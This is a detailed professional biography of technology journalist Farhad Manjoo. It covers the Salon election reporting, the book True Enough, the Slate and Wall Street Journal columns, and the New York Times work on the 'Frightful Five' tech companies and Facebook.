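# Farhad Manjoo: a professional biography of the technology columnist, from Salon and Slate to New York Times Opinion

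## Student editor, Salon reporter and author of True Enough (to 2008)

Farhad Manjoo (born 1978) is an American journalist who has written about technology and its effects on business, politics and the news since the end of the first dot-com boom. They (the pronoun Manjoo asked for in a 2019 column) started at Wired News and then reported for the online magazine Salon from 2002 to 2008. They went on to write technology columns for Slate (2008 to September 2013), The Wall Street Journal (September 2013 to January 2014) and The New York Times, where they wrote "State of the Art" from February 2014. They moved to the Times's opinion department in late 2018, left it in 2023, and wrote an occasional column for Slate in 2024. According to Aspen Ideas' *Farhad Manjoo*, a speaker biography from the "State of the Art" years, they were also a contributing writer at the business magazine Fast Company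 from 2009 to 2013.

Manjoo worked at the Times first as a news columnist and then as an opinion columnist. The news column, "State of the Art", ran in the Business Day section. A news columnist writes analysis and reviews, and may reach a verdict on a phone or a merger, but answers to the newsroom's editors and follows its rules. An opinion columnist works for a separate department and is paid to argue for their own views. The move to Opinion changed what Manjoo was free to write and what readers could fairly criticize Manjoo for.

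### Cornell and Wired News

Manjoo's family left South Africa when Manjoo was eight and settled in Southern California. Manjoo graduated from Cornell University in 2000 with a degree in economics, but admitted in *Tech Savvy*, a Cornell Alumni Magazine interview given during Manjoo's months at the Wall Street Journal, that "I was mostly at the newspaper." That was The Cornell Daily Sun, the student daily, where Manjoo became editor-in-chief. They also interned at the alumni magazine.

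Manjoo's first job was at Wired News, just as the boom was ending. "It was scary," Manjoo told Cornell Alumni Magazine, recalling that many colleagues lost their jobs, though Manjoo did not, and that for a while people around San Francisco seemed to lose faith in the internet. Technology was then a niche beat, like health care, because most people encountered it only at work. Manjoo cited the iPod as an example of how hard it was to understand what was happening at the time. When Apple launched it shortly after the September 11 attacks, Manjoo took it for a small gadget from a company past its best. Manjoo concluded that technology writers overestimate what a new device will do soon and underestimate what it will do eventually.

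### Salon and the 2004 election

At Salon, Manjoo covered more politics than their later career would suggest, including the problems of electronic voting machines. By 2008 they also ran Machinist, a daily blog on gadgets and technology culture and policy, according to *Farhad Manjoo, "True Enough"* (2008), a public discussion with Manjoo that summer on The WELL, one of the oldest online communities.

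Manjoo's voting coverage led to the best-documented dispute of the Salon years. On June 1, 2006, Rolling Stone published *Was the 2004 Election Stolen?*, a long article by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then president of the environmental group Waterkeeper Alliance. Kennedy (2006) argued that Republicans had kept more than 350,000 Ohioans from voting or from having their votes counted, enough to have cost the Democrat, John Kerry, the White House. George W. Bush had won Ohio in 2004, and with it the presidency, by about 118,600 votes. Within two days, Manjoo replied to Kennedy's claims one at a time in Salon's *Was the 2004 election stolen?* (2006), with the answer "No" in the headline. Kennedy (2006) wrote a rejoinder for Salon, and Manjoo answered that too.

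The largest item was the 174,000 voters who, by Kennedy's count, gave up because of long queues. He cited a study by the Democratic National Committee. Manjoo found that the body of the study gave a smaller figure, about 129,543, and that the study also estimated those voters would have split evenly between the candidates. Manjoo then calculated that even if Kerry had received two-thirds of the lost votes, he would have gained about 86,000 to Bush's 43,000, and Bush would still have won, with his lead cut from 118,000 to 75,000.

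Kennedy pointed out that the study's own summary gave a higher total, 3 percent of voters. Manjoo granted that the summary and the body disagreed. But the summary's figure included some 48,000 people who never went to the polls, some because an absentee ballot had not arrived or because they had heard of registration problems. Kennedy also distrusted the even split, since people polled months after an election tend to overstate their support for the winner. Manjoo answered that the count of discouraged voters came from the same late poll. That only partly answers the objection, because people may misremember whom they favored and still remember leaving a queue. The sample was also small. The researchers polled 1,201 Ohioans, and 2 percent of that is about two dozen people. The two-thirds calculation is the stronger argument, because it does not depend on the even split. Applied to Kennedy's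 full 174,000, it would still have moved the margin by only 58,000.

Kennedy added 30,000 voters from a purge of the rolls. Officials in Cleveland, Cincinnati and Toledo had deleted more than 300,000 names, and he assumed that one in ten belonged to a real, eligible voter. Manjoo objected that Ohio law required officials to cancel the registrations of people who had not voted over two federal elections, and that nobody could know whether the names were "even real people." The second objection was careless, and Kennedy responded with the case of Barbara George, a 66-year-old who had lived in the same house for 44 years and found that she could not vote. Her case shows that the purge affected real voters, but it doesn't support the estimate of 30,000 or show how they would have voted. Kennedy's figure of 72,000 voters lost to registration errors was more clearly wrong, because the Cleveland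 group behind it had counted about 42,500 votes as lost and another 30,000 only as at risk.

Kennedy's other evidence concerned votes that officials did count. In twelve rural counties Ellen Connally, a little-known liberal running for the state Supreme Court, had received 19,621 more votes than Kerry, and Kennedy inferred that someone had shifted Kerry votes to Bush. Manjoo found that in 2000 Alice Resnick, a Democratic candidate for the same court, had outpolled Al Gore in 81 counties. Ohio ballots do not list a party for these judges, so a Bush voter could pick Connally without knowing her politics. Kennedy replied that Gore had stopped campaigning in Ohio and that Resnick was a popular incumbent. Cliff Arnebeck, a lawyer in litigation over both elections, argued similarly in *Arnebeck Response To RFK Jnr. 04 Election Article*, accepting Manjoo's figures but calling the 2000 race truly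 exceptional. These objections weaken the comparison with 2000, but they leave the unlabeled ballot as an innocent explanation that Kennedy needed to rule out.

Kennedy also cited the exit polls, which are interviews with voters as they leave the polling place. They showed Kerry ahead in four states that he lost, and Kennedy quoted the researcher Steven Freeman's estimate that the odds of such errors occurring by chance in three key states were 1 in 660,000. Manjoo answered that nobody blamed chance. Warren Mitofsky, who ran the poll, thought his interviewers had reached slightly too many Kerry voters. Kennedy countered that 56 percent of voters in Bush's strongholds had agreed to an interview, compared with 53 percent in Kerry's, which looks like the opposite of what we would expect if Mitofsky were right.

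Manjoo, drawing on the political scientist Mark Lindeman, pointed out that a precinct's average response rate does not show which voters refused. The article's worked example contains an arithmetic error. In the example, 53 percent of Bush voters and 59 percent of Kerry voters responded in the Bush strongholds, and 50 and 56 percent in the Kerry ones. The article takes simple averages of these rates, but one candidate had at least 80 percent of the vote in each of these precincts, so the majority's rate should count about four times as much. With that weighting, the averages are roughly 54 and 55 percent, and the pattern reverses. Other rates do fit the data (55 and 60 percent in the Bush strongholds, 49 and 54 in the Kerry ones), so the error does not undermine Manjoo's conclusion.

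Salon received hundreds of letters about Manjoo's critique of Kennedy, most of them negative, and its editor, Joan Walsh, published a defense, according to The Forward's *Dems Divided Over Reports of Stolen 2004 Election*. Ron Baiman, a statistician whom Kennedy had cited, dismissed the critique as "superficial and erroneous nonsense" in the headline of his 2006 response, *Manjoo RFK Jnr. Critique Superficial & Erroneous*. Cleveland Magazine's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Nut Job* sided with Manjoo. Its writer checked Kennedy's sources and found that he had made careless calculations and presented incompetence as a plot.

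Manjoo and Kennedy appeared together on WNYC's *Where Every Vote Didn't Count*, where their positions turned out to be closer than in their articles. Manjoo agreed that some Republican tactics had been deliberate attempts to reduce voting. Kennedy said that nobody could ever prove whether the theft had succeeded, because officials had derailed the recount. He had earlier complained that Manjoo had not discussed the recount, and Manjoo's written reply did not address it. Their remaining disagreement was partly political. Manjoo thought that a weak claim of theft would discourage legislators from pursuing the election reform that both wanted. Kennedy was still insisting that the election had been stolen seventeen years later, when Poynter (2023) listed his conspiracy theories.

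### The argument of True Enough

The angry mail gave Manjoo some of the early inspiration for a book. Manjoo recalled on The WELL that within a day of the 2004 vote, people online had produced elaborate, official-sounding proofs of fraud, and several readers wrote to say in effect that they knew Bush had stolen it, whatever the evidence. In *True Enough: Learning to Live in a Post-Fact Society*, Manjoo (2008) treated this as one example of a "post-fact society", in which groups hold different beliefs about the facts as well as different opinions. An extract from the book, published as *…And Nothing But the Truth* (Manjoo), illustrates the difference. Americans who quarrel over health care mostly agree that tens of millions of people lack insurance, but differ over what to do about it. Whether Kerry earned his Vietnam medals is a question of fact, yet the parties still gave opposite answers.

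Manjoo's explanation starts from the claim that people who can choose among blogs, cable channels and talk radio pick what suits them. The extract relies on a 2006 experiment by Shanto Iyengar of Stanford and Richard Morin of The Washington Post. One group of participants rated how interesting they found a set of headlines with no source attached. Another group rated the same headlines with logos assigned at random from Fox News, NPR, CNN and the BBC. The Fox logo tripled the appeal of stories about Iraq or national politics to Republicans. Democrats leaned toward CNN and NPR, but less strongly. These preferences extended to travel and sports stories, which are hardly partisan. Because the logos were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that the label itself drives the choice, though it did not test what people believed after reading.

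People also see the same evidence differently, so sharing a source would not solve the problem. The book's example is a rough football game between Dartmouth and Princeton in 1951. Researchers showed film of it to students at both colleges and asked them to note the infractions. According to David Cay Johnston's review in Columbia Journalism Review, Princeton students saw more than twice as many infractions by Dartmouth as by their own team, while Dartmouth students saw roughly equal numbers but called more of Princeton's flagrant. The columnist Nicholas Kristof simplified the findings in a passage that the blog post *Read This Book Now* (2008) reproduced, writing that each group was convinced that the other had cheated worse.

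People might still defer to experts, but they are poor at recognizing them. Manjoo said on The WELL that this had become harder for two reasons. Specialties have grown so narrow that a scientist who studies how ice reflects sunlight may know little about ancient climates, and the growing number of partisan outlets each need their own experts. People then judge expertise largely by a white coat, a credential or a confident tone. After the 2004 vote, a mathematician in Utah announced that Florida's returns showed hacked counting machines. Political scientists who had studied Florida's elections saw that the theory was wrong, but she had a mathematician's credentials, and for a time her theory spread faster than their correction.

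The last part of the argument is that an outlet gains little commercially by being fair, because strong partisans tend to read even a balanced report as slanted against them. Manjoo's example was Lou Dobbs, the CNN host who had turned from an admirer of big business into an angry populist. Manjoo was less interested in Dobbs's motives than in the market, where anger paid better than objectivity.

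The Swift Boat affair, the book's main political case, illustrates all of this. In May 2004 a group of Vietnam veterans held a press conference in Washington to accuse Kerry of dishonorable conduct in the war. They offered no evidence, and the national press all but ignored them for three months, so they went to conservative talk radio instead. Bloggers took up the charges, supporters passed around videos and documents, and by August cable news was covering the group heavily. The big newspapers and networks then checked the claims and debunked most of them, to little effect. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 68 percent of Republicans who had seen the group's first advertisement found it believable, and 73 percent of Democrats found it unbelievable.

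Manjoo's account is persuasive in tracing the campaign from radio to blogs to cable, because readers can follow that route. Manjoo also wrote that the campaign derailed Kerry's candidacy, but a survey of who believed an advertisement cannot show that.

### What reviewers accepted, and the book after 2016

*True Enough* drew a fair amount of notice for a first book by a web reporter, including articles in The Washington Post and the Toronto Star in April 2008. Reviewers mostly liked the psychology. Johnston called the focus on audiences "novel and eye-opening," but he ended more hopefully than Manjoo, trusting that truth prevails if enough people push for it. Publishers Weekly praised the analysis as perceptive but found some of it repetitive.

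Critics questioned whether technology was the cause. Boing Boing's *True Enough* (2008) accepted that Americans now "know" incompatible things, but listed things people had "known" for centuries without a network, such as that phrenology worked. The writer Steven Johnson, debating Manjoo in Slate, compared the charge that the web amplifies deception to judging New York more dangerous than Baltimore by the number of murders alone, since a larger medium holds more of everything, including falsehoods. Technology Liberation Front's *truth online* (2008) quoted Johnson with approval. Bob Rossney, who led the WELL discussion, dated the collapse of shared authority to the years between 1968 and 1976, when, he argued, people in authority had abused it.

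Manjoo conceded that wishful belief is old, but answered on The WELL that people could now easily find fellow believers and pass around documents that look like proof. As for authority, they said radio and television had created the mainstream and newer technology had broken it up.

The experiments cannot settle this. Students misread a film in the 1950s, which shows that the bias exists but did not need the internet. The extract's best evidence of change comes from Pew Research Center polls. In the 1990s Republicans and Democrats had rated the economy much alike. In early 2006, 56 percent of Republicans and 23 percent of Democrats called it excellent or good, and the gap remained between people with similar incomes. The polls do not link this shift to what people read or watched. The book also contains a counterexample, a false belief that most of the country shared. In 2003 almost 70 percent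 of Americans thought that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the September 11 attacks. Manjoo conceded on The WELL that some ideas still crossed the niches, but maintained that fewer did.

Manjoo offered no remedy beyond "just say no?" when asked in WNYC's *The Convenient Untruths* how to fight something that feels so good.

Events in 2016 and 2017 renewed interest in the book. Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year for 2016, as *Post-truth politics and why the antidote isn't simply 'fact-checking' and truth* recounts, and in January 2017 a White House adviser defended a false claim about the size of the inauguration crowd as "alternative facts." Manjoo came to regard *True Enough*, with some chagrin, as an accurate prediction. The book holds up well as a description, but the events of 2016 did not settle Johnson and Rossney's question of whether technology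 was the main cause. The book also gave critics something to use against Manjoo. When Manjoo's account of getting the news from print came under attack in March 2018, The Tyee's *How Times Shrugged Falsehood* (2018) pointed out that the writer of this "fanciful crowd-pleaser" had published a book about fake news ten years earlier.

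## Technology columnist at Slate and The Wall Street Journal (2008 to January 2014)

A few months after *True Enough* came out, the online magazine Slate hired Manjoo away from its rival Salon. Slate announced the move on July 14, 2008, according to Talking Biz News' *Slate hires tech writer from Salon* (2008). Manjoo was to write a twice-weekly column on how technology affects politics, business, culture and society, and could also cover new gadgets. David Plotz, Slate's editor, said Manjoo was enthusiastic about innovation but kept "a skeptical eye" on trends and products. Manjoo also answered readers' questions in an occasional advice column, "Dear Farhad", and wrote for Fast Company from 2009.

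Manjoo was often a guest on radio shows. In May 2013, the host of Talk of the Nation, NPR's national call-in show, introduced Manjoo as a frequent guest (NPR transcript, *A Look Ahead At The Future Of Tech*, 2013). Manjoo also appeared on the New York station WNYC to discuss hacked iPad emails, facial recognition, Rupert Murdoch's iPad-only newspaper and how BuzzFeed found its material.

A typical column took an everyday question, answered it firmly near the top and then addressed readers' likely objections. Manjoo told Cornell Alumni Magazine that expecting harsh comments made them think about those objections in advance. They tried to read every comment, partly to catch factual errors, but even negative comments they knew were wrong bothered them. "Nothing puts me in a worse mood than a negative comment," they said. Still, after a column against bringing dogs to the office drew a lot of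 reaction, Manjoo said, "I still think I'm right."

### One space or two

By Manjoo's account, the most popular of these columns was *Space Invaders*, published on January 11, 2011. In it, Manjoo (2011) wrote that typing two spaces after a period is "totally, completely, utterly, and inarguably wrong." Manjoo was responding to an objection raised at a Thanksgiving dinner, where everyone else at the table, including doctors and programmers, thought two spaces were correct and wanted to know who said otherwise.

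Manjoo attributed the one-space rule to typographers. Early typesetters spaced sentences any way they liked, but European printers settled on a single space around the start of the twentieth century, and Americans soon followed. Then offices filled with manual typewriters, which give every letter the same width, so lines look loose and readers have trouble seeing where a sentence ends. Typists added a second space to mark the break. Proportional type, in which narrow letters take less room, came back with electric typewriters and computers from the 1970s on, but people kept typing two spaces. The major style guides ask for one space, although the American Psychological Association's guide then allowed two in drafts.

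Late in the column, Manjoo gave up part of this case. Typographers say that the wider gap makes text harder to read, but they could point to no study that shows it, so Manjoo argued instead that a page of double spaces looks full of holes. That is a matter of taste, which is hard to reconcile with "inarguably." The history is also disputed. The New Atlantis quoted a rebuttal that called the typewriter story "a fairy tale" and said that printers had used much wider spaces between sentences before the single space became standard, and that typists were imitating existing practice. If so, the second space was never a typists' mistake, and the best reason left for using a single space is that editors now expect it, which is still a decent reason.

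Manjoo had not expected the column to bother anyone. Some readers called Manjoo stupid and others courageous, and Manjoo concluded that nobody can predict what will take off online. Slate (2015) later released an audio version and called the column a "classic takedown." The column's overstatement was much of the fun, and it did no harm on such a small subject.

### "How Black People Use Twitter"

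An article about race had already caused Manjoo more serious trouble in August 2010. In *How black people use Twitter*, Manjoo (2010) asked why many of the topics on Twitter's "trending topics" list were joke hashtags (labels that users attach to a post so that others can find it) that seemed to start among young black users.

The article follows the hashtag #wordsthatleadtotrouble from a Sunday morning, when a young woman in Hollywood first posted it. A woman in South Africa made it bawdier, a user with almost 12,000 followers added a long series of jokes, and by Monday it was on Twitter's list of trending topics. Manjoo judged from the profile pictures that nearly all the early participants were black, and called this kind of tag a "blacktag."

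Baratunde Thurston, then web editor of the satirical paper The Onion, offered a cultural explanation, connecting the tags with the Dozens, an African American tradition of trading witty insults. Manjoo found this incomplete, because many of the popular tags were not insults, and people of all races insult one another online without reaching the top of the list. Manjoo argued that young black users followed one another more readily, reposted one another more often and addressed more of their posts to other users, forming tight clusters that gave their conversations a better chance of reaching the list.

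The evidence for this was thin. Manjoo had watched several tags from start to finish and spoken to a few researchers, among them Brendan Meeder of Carnegie Mellon University. An Edison Media Research survey had also found that nearly a quarter of Twitter's users were black, about double the black share of the population, but Adweek's *Why Are Black People So Good at Tweeting?* noted that its margin of error was so high that it settled little. A later study of 505 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago found that 37 percent of the African American students used Twitter in 2010, against 21 percent of the white students, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). That study measured how many students on one campus used the site and did not test the idea about clusters.

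Much of the anger was about the presentation. Slate had illustrated the article with Twitter's blue bird colored brown and wearing a baseball cap. Ramos-Chapman (2010), in *Friday Twitter Break*, described how the blogger InnyVinny replied by drawing a varied flock of brown birds to show that black people do not all tweet alike. The academic writer Dr. Goddess made the same objection in prose, and Hoffberger, in *The demystification of "Black Twitter"*, agreed with her and called Manjoo's article "distastefully hyperbolic." A contributor to MediaCommons' *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Black Twitter?* accused Manjoo of fetishizing the way black users talked to one another. A milder critic, in Snarkmarket's *Prejudged*, had "expected worse" and thought the reputations of Slate and Manjoo had turned people against the article before they read it.

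In *How Black People May Or May Not Use Twitter* (Sanders, 2010), Manjoo told NPR that they had known the article would offend people and had thought the question worth the risk. The question was reasonable, but the critics were right about the title. People who join a few popular hashtags may not resemble the many black users who never do, and finding out would have required comparing a broad sample of accounts. Manjoo did limit the main claim to young people and warn of "loads of caveats," but the title and the drawing didn't reflect those limits.

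### How far people read

Manjoo had long suspected that commenters did not finish the articles, because so many raised points that came up further down the page. Manjoo's June 2013 Slate column, *How people read online*, offered some evidence for this. Josh Schwartz, a data scientist at the traffic-analysis firm Chartbeat, had measured how far visitors scrolled.

Of every 161 people who opened the page, 61 left immediately. Of the 100 who stayed, five never scrolled, and about half got no further than the middle of the article. A quarter scrolled past 1,600 pixels on a page where the text typically ran to 2,000. On other sites that Chartbeat measured, the typical reader got slightly further, to the 60 percent mark, but one in ten never scrolled. Manjoo wrote the column as a countdown, saying goodbye to readers at the points where the data showed them leaving, and ended it with "Kicker TK",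 newsroom shorthand for a closing line not yet written.

The figures are less bleak than the joke because they record the position of the top of the browser window. Manjoo mentioned that a typical window was 700 pixels tall, so someone who stopped at the 1,000th pixel could see down to the 1,700th, which is most of a typical article. But people can scroll past a paragraph without reading it, so the measure may also overstate how much they read.

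Manjoo's second claim was that many people tweet links to articles they have not finished. Chartbeat could not tell which readers had tweeted, so Schwartz could only compare the number of tweets about each article with how far its readers scrolled. He found a very weak relationship, but that would also be the result if the few people who finished an article were the ones who shared it. Manjoo admitted this limitation, but so far down the page that, by the column's own figures, many readers would have left before reaching it.

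### Robots and the four giants

Manjoo's most ambitious work for Slate was a September 2011 series, reported over several months, on whether machines would take the jobs of highly educated people. The introduction, *Will Robots Steal Your Job?* (2011), starts from research by the MIT economist David Autor, who had found that jobs needing a moderate amount of training, such as secretarial and factory work, had been shrinking since the 1980s, while jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale grew. Autor attributed much of this to computers, which are good at routine tasks. Manjoo argued that poorly paid physical work was safe for now, because plenty of people would do it cheaply, and that professionals were therefore next.

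The series covered one profession at a time, starting with pharmacy, where Manjoo's father worked, and medicine, where Manjoo's wife worked, followed by writing, law and science. Manjoo predicted that within a decade machines would diagnose diseases, dispense drugs, handle lawsuits, make fundamental scientific discoveries and write articles like those in the series. Manjoo had seen a pill-dispensing robot the size of a room and software that could find cervical cancer on a slide. Manjoo accepted that cheap robotic lawyers would be good for people who could not afford human ones, but worried about lawyers with ten years' experience and the prospect of a partnership.

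Manjoo laid out economists' standard reply. Agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and only 2 percent in 2000. Machinery had displaced millions of people, but food became cheaper, workers moved into other industries and the economy grew. Manjoo put this to Martin Ford, a software developer who had self-published a book on automation in 2009. Ford answered that the new industries would need few people, and cited the small staffs of Google, Facebook, Netflix and Twitter. His examples do not quite answer the argument. When food got cheaper, people spent the savings on all sorts of things, and jobs appeared wherever they spent them, so counting employees at the most advanced firms misses many of the new jobs.

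The economist John Horton thought his profession was right not to be alarmed. In *We can always get jobs working at the local robot factory*, he pointed to North Dakota, where new technology had set off an oil boom that drew in thousands of workers and pushed unemployment close to zero. One boom shows that technology can raise the demand for labor, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

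The series' forecast of what machines would be able to do looks good in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, The Decoder reported. The forecast about jobs is harder to judge. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, which helps them do their jobs rather than replacing them.

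A few weeks after the robots series, Fast Company published Manjoo's first long statement of a theme that they kept for years. Manjoo (2011), in *The Great Tech War Of 2012*, argued that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had outgrown their old descriptions as a store, a maker of electronics, a social network and a search engine. Manjoo predicted that over the next two years the four companies would collide in phones, tablets, apps and social networking, push into publishing, television, advertising and finance, and leave everyone else further behind. As an example of what happened to challengers, Manjoo cited Hewlett-Packard, which had spent $1.2 billion on the phone maker Palm, released a tablet to compete with Apple's and withdrawn it after 49 days. In an interview carried by KIOS (2011), a public radio station, Manjoo said that the four were "trying to disrupt every other business in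 the economy."

Silicon UK largely agreed but thought the timetable was too short, and expected the contest to last a decade. It also noted how much the four companies relied on one another, with Apple's phones using Google's maps and search, for instance. Manjoo's treatment of Microsoft has held up less well. The article described it as a company that could only react to the other four, but Manjoo later included it in the Frightful Five. The mood was also different in 2011, when Manjoo thought customers could look forward to "cooler and cooler products."

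### Four months at The Wall Street Journal

The Wall Street Journal announced Manjoo's hiring in a memo on September 4, 2013, which Roush (2013) printed in *Manjoo hired to write WSJ tech column*. According to the memo, Manjoo was turning the Fast Company article into a book for Simon & Schuster. Jonathan Krim, the paper's technology editor, wanted two columns a week, at least one of them in print. The Journal was about to lose its best-known technology writers, Walt Mossberg and Kara Swisher, who were preparing to take the staff of their site AllThingsD elsewhere, as Kirkland (2014) recalled for the journalism institute Poynter. Manjoo's last Slate column ran on September 20, and the new job began three days later.

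Manjoo used the same method at the Journal as at Slate. In early November, Manjoo attacked Silicon Valley's "superiority complex" in response to a talk by Balaji Srinivasan, a co-founder of a genetics company, who wanted technologists to build their own society outside the United States. Manjoo met him and found him charming, but thought his idea was naive because the industry depended on American customers, courts, pension money and government research. Think Silicon Valley's *Does Silicon Valley Have an Arrogance Problem?* replied that outsiders should not confuse strong conviction with arrogance. That may be a fair description of most people who work there, but Manjoo was criticizing what a few of the industry's stars were saying in public.

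A month later Jeff Bezos announced on television that Amazon was working on delivery by drone. Manjoo (2013) dismissed the announcement as "little more than puffery" that would get shoppers talking about Amazon at the start of the holiday season, but still welcomed it. Manjoo thought fear of surveillance had crowded out discussion of what drones could do well. One startup, Matternet, planned a chain of landing stations through which small drones would relay medicine to places without usable roads, carrying four pounds 25 miles for about a dollar. Another expected crop photography to be the first big market in rich countries. Manjoo was careful about timing, and told city dwellers that for much of the next decade they should expect deliveries by self-driving truck sooner than by drone. The case for the benefits was weaker because it came almost entirely from the founders of two drone companies.

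Manjoo could talk less freely about politics at the Journal than at Slate, where they had tweeted whatever they liked, including during the 2008 and 2012 elections. In an interview with The Awl, excerpted in Roush (2014), *NYT's tech columnist Manjoo tones down his Tweets*, Manjoo said the Journal, and later the Times, told them to tone down their tweets. Manjoo added that readers also react more strongly when a newspaper columnist takes a side.

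Manjoo's job at the Journal was brief. In October 2013 David Pogue, who had written the Times's "State of the Art" column for 13 years, announced that he was leaving for Yahoo. On January 16, 2014, Roush (2014) relayed in *WSJ's Manjoo to become NYT's tech reviewer* a report by Peter Kafka of the technology site Re/code that Manjoo would replace Pogue. Cohen, a Times reporter, described the Times job as reviewing new software and devices.

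Manjoo explained the move in a LinkedIn post. They had been at the Journal for about a month when Pogue resigned, and wrote that they were "not actually very disappointed", because the new job and colleagues were "pretty much perfect." The wording suggests they had wanted Pogue's column and thought they had missed their chance. In the part of the post quoted in *Manjoo* (Roush, 2014), they said that until a couple of weeks earlier they had expected to stay at the Journal for a long time. They compared the decision to choosing between two pieces of cake, and worried that leaving so soon would reflect badly on their character and on the paper.

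*Farhad Manjoo Quits WSJ After 15 Seconds To Join NYT* was harsher, calling Manjoo's recent work less insightful than the Slate columns. It joked that Manjoo had been practicing to become Pogue, whose readers the writer assumed were bewildered grandparents. Roush reported that Krim replaced Manjoo with Christopher Mims, a technology writer from Quartz. Manjoo started at the Times in February.

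## The "State of the Art" column at The New York Times (2014 to 2018)

"State of the Art" was a product-review column when Manjoo took it over. David Pogue had inherited it from Peter H. Lewis in 2000, when it ran in a separate technology section called Circuits, and the Times moved it to the front of the business section in 2006. *NYTimes tech columnist Pogue leaving for Yahoo* (Roush, 2013) includes a memo in which the business editor, Dean Murphy, described Pogue's work there simply as reviews. In a guest column from December 2013, for example, the technology journalist Molly Wood tried a Mac Pro desktop that Apple had lent her. It cost more than $8,000, and she compared it to a Ferrari that a few rich people would buy to go fast.

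The Times hired Manjoo to write the same kind of column. Within a week, it also gave Wood a job that included reviewing products and running its consumer technology coverage, according to *NY Times names deputy tech editor* (Roush, 2014). That probably left Manjoo freer to write about other things. Manjoo kept writing about gadgets, and a 2018 conference biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals still listed device reviews first. In one column, Manjoo described installing cameras in the shared rooms of the family home and keeping a week of footage at a time. Another, in 2017, defended Donald Trump's spelling mistakes. But from 2016 on, Manjoo's main subject was the power of five companies.

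### The Frightful Five

In *Tech's 'Frightful 5' Will Dominate Digital Life for Foreseeable Future* (2016), Manjoo argued that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft were getting larger, more entrenched and better protected from competition "by just about every metric." The first four came from the 2011 Fast Company article, and Manjoo added Microsoft. By October 2017, Manjoo was writing a series about the group, and explained the argument at length in a public radio interview, Fresh Air's *How 5 Tech Giants Have Become More Like Governments Than Companies* (2017). At the time, they were five of the ten most valuable companies on the American stock market.

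Manjoo thought that new companies could still do well, but that their success was now limited because they had to go through the Five to reach their customers. This was at odds with Silicon Valley's favorite story, in which two people in a garage overthrow a giant. An app maker sold through Apple's or Google's store, which kept 30 percent of the price. It advertised on Facebook and Google, and often rented its computers from Amazon or Google. Netflix, for example, kept its films on servers owned by Amazon, which also made television shows. So the Five earned money from the success of smaller companies, including their competitors, and could copy whatever worked.

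Manjoo's main example was Snap, the maker of Snapchat, an app for sending pictures that disappear. Facebook offered $3 billion for the company, and Snap refused. Facebook then copied Stories, Snapchat's slideshow of a user's day. The version on Instagram, which Facebook owned, became far more popular than the original. Snap also paid Google about half its revenue for hosting, by Manjoo's account, and had to compete with both Google and Facebook for advertisers. Instagram launched its version of Stories in August 2016, before Snap sold shares to the public in 2017, so investors already knew about the threat when they bought. Manjoo mistakenly told Fresh Air that the copying came right after the share sale.

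Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, attacked two of the columns in the autumn of 2017. It argued that customers gain when a big company copies a rival, since people who never opened Snapchat got Stories anyway. It also cited Snap's share documents, in which the company said that renting Google's computers spared it the cost of building data centers. It added that many founders hope to sell to a larger company, as the founders of YouTube and Instagram did before either company had steady revenue.

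The point about hosting is sound, and Manjoo's image of Google "feeding off Snap's carcass" was overdone for a company that was still gaining users. But Manjoo's claim was about which companies end up large, and a start-up can have cheap hosting and sell for a good price while still facing a limit on its growth. The blog also cited Snap's share price as a sign of health when the shares were trading below their original offer price. One of Manjoo's own columns offered better evidence against the claim, reporting that many of the investors and executives Manjoo had interviewed thought the huge sums going into start-ups kept competition open.

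Manjoo applied the argument to households in a May 2017 Times quiz that asked readers to rank the five companies by how easily they could live without them. NextDraft's *Your Tech Overlords* quoted Manjoo's view that the companies were "essentially inescapable" for anyone who wanted to take part in modern life. Part of the reason was how much they owned. Giving up Facebook also meant giving up Instagram and WhatsApp, and giving up Google meant losing YouTube and the navigation app Waze. A household that dropped Amazon but kept Netflix would still be paying Amazon indirectly.

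One reader, the writer Thomas Goetz, tried the exercise in *At the Mercy of the Tech Gods*. He found it easy to part with Facebook and Microsoft but felt locked in to Apple, where his photos and music were. His answer supports Manjoo's point that it is hard to leave a company that already holds your things, but it also suggests that "inescapable" was too strong for at least two of the five companies.

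Manjoo thought that American antitrust law was badly suited to stopping any of this. Before the 1980s, the government had been quicker to block mergers. Then a group of economists and lawyers known as the Chicago School, along with the Reagan administration, persuaded regulators to look mostly at prices. Amazon passed that test easily because its investors accepted small profits in return for growth, which let it keep prices low. It was also still only about a quarter the size of Walmart. (Manjoo put its share of American retail at about 8 percent, which is too high, since all online shopping came to about 9 percent.) Critics on the left wanted regulators to also consider suppliers and neighboring industries, and to ask what Amazon could do once it had built the warehouses and delivery network that everyone else would need.

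Project DISCO replied that laws on privacy, consumer protection and intellectual property already covered these companies, and that without higher prices or less innovation, the complaint was only about size. Manjoo's case did rest largely on harm that Amazon, whose prices were low in 2017, might do later.

The forecast has had a mixed record. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, won an enormous young audience without selling itself to any of the Five. In November 2025, a federal judge cited competition from TikTok in ruling that Facebook's parent company, Meta, did not hold a monopoly in social networking. OpenAI also became a serious rival to Google, but it relied on Microsoft's money and computers, which is much closer to what Manjoo described. In August 2024, another judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so existing law had more force than Manjoo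 expected. All five companies are far larger than they were in 2016.

### Facebook and the 2016 election

Trump's victory gave Manjoo a more urgent reason to worry about the Five. In April 2017, The New York Times Magazine ran Manjoo's long article on Facebook, "Can Facebook Fix Its Own Worst Bug?", as its cover story. Axios' *How Facebook wrestles with dominance* (2017) published extracts. Manjoo wrote that nothing in 17 years of covering Silicon Valley had shaken it as much as Trump's victory, and that people there had "a nagging feeling of complicity."

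The article focused on News Feed, the stream of posts that Facebook selects for each user. Manjoo thought that calling it the most influential source of information in history was only a slight exaggeration. The people who ran it measured what users did on the site, tried to work out what users found "meaningful", and gave them more of it, rather than making editorial judgments. Facebook had fought clickbait successfully, but rumor and propaganda were harder to fight because many people want to read them. Manjoo concluded that Facebook might have to ignore what its users liked, which it had never done.

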